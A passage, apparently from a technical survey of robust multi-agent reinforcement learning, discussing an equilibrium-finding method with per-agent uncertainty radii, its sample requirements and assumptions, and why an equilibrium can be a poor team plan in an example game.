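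Methods for games avoid this by looking for an equilibrium instead of a joint maximum. Wang's November 2026 result allows a different radius for each agent and finds a robust coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint plan in which no agent can improve its own worst case by ignoring its part. The number of samples needed depends on the size of the largest single action set, not on the number of joint actions. The method assumes known rewards, so it too leaves out the immediate damage from a wrong action. An equilibrium may also be a poor plan for a team. In the A/B/C game, B/B is an equilibrium even though A/A would earn 8, because an agent that switches to A alone lowers the reward from 0 to −12.
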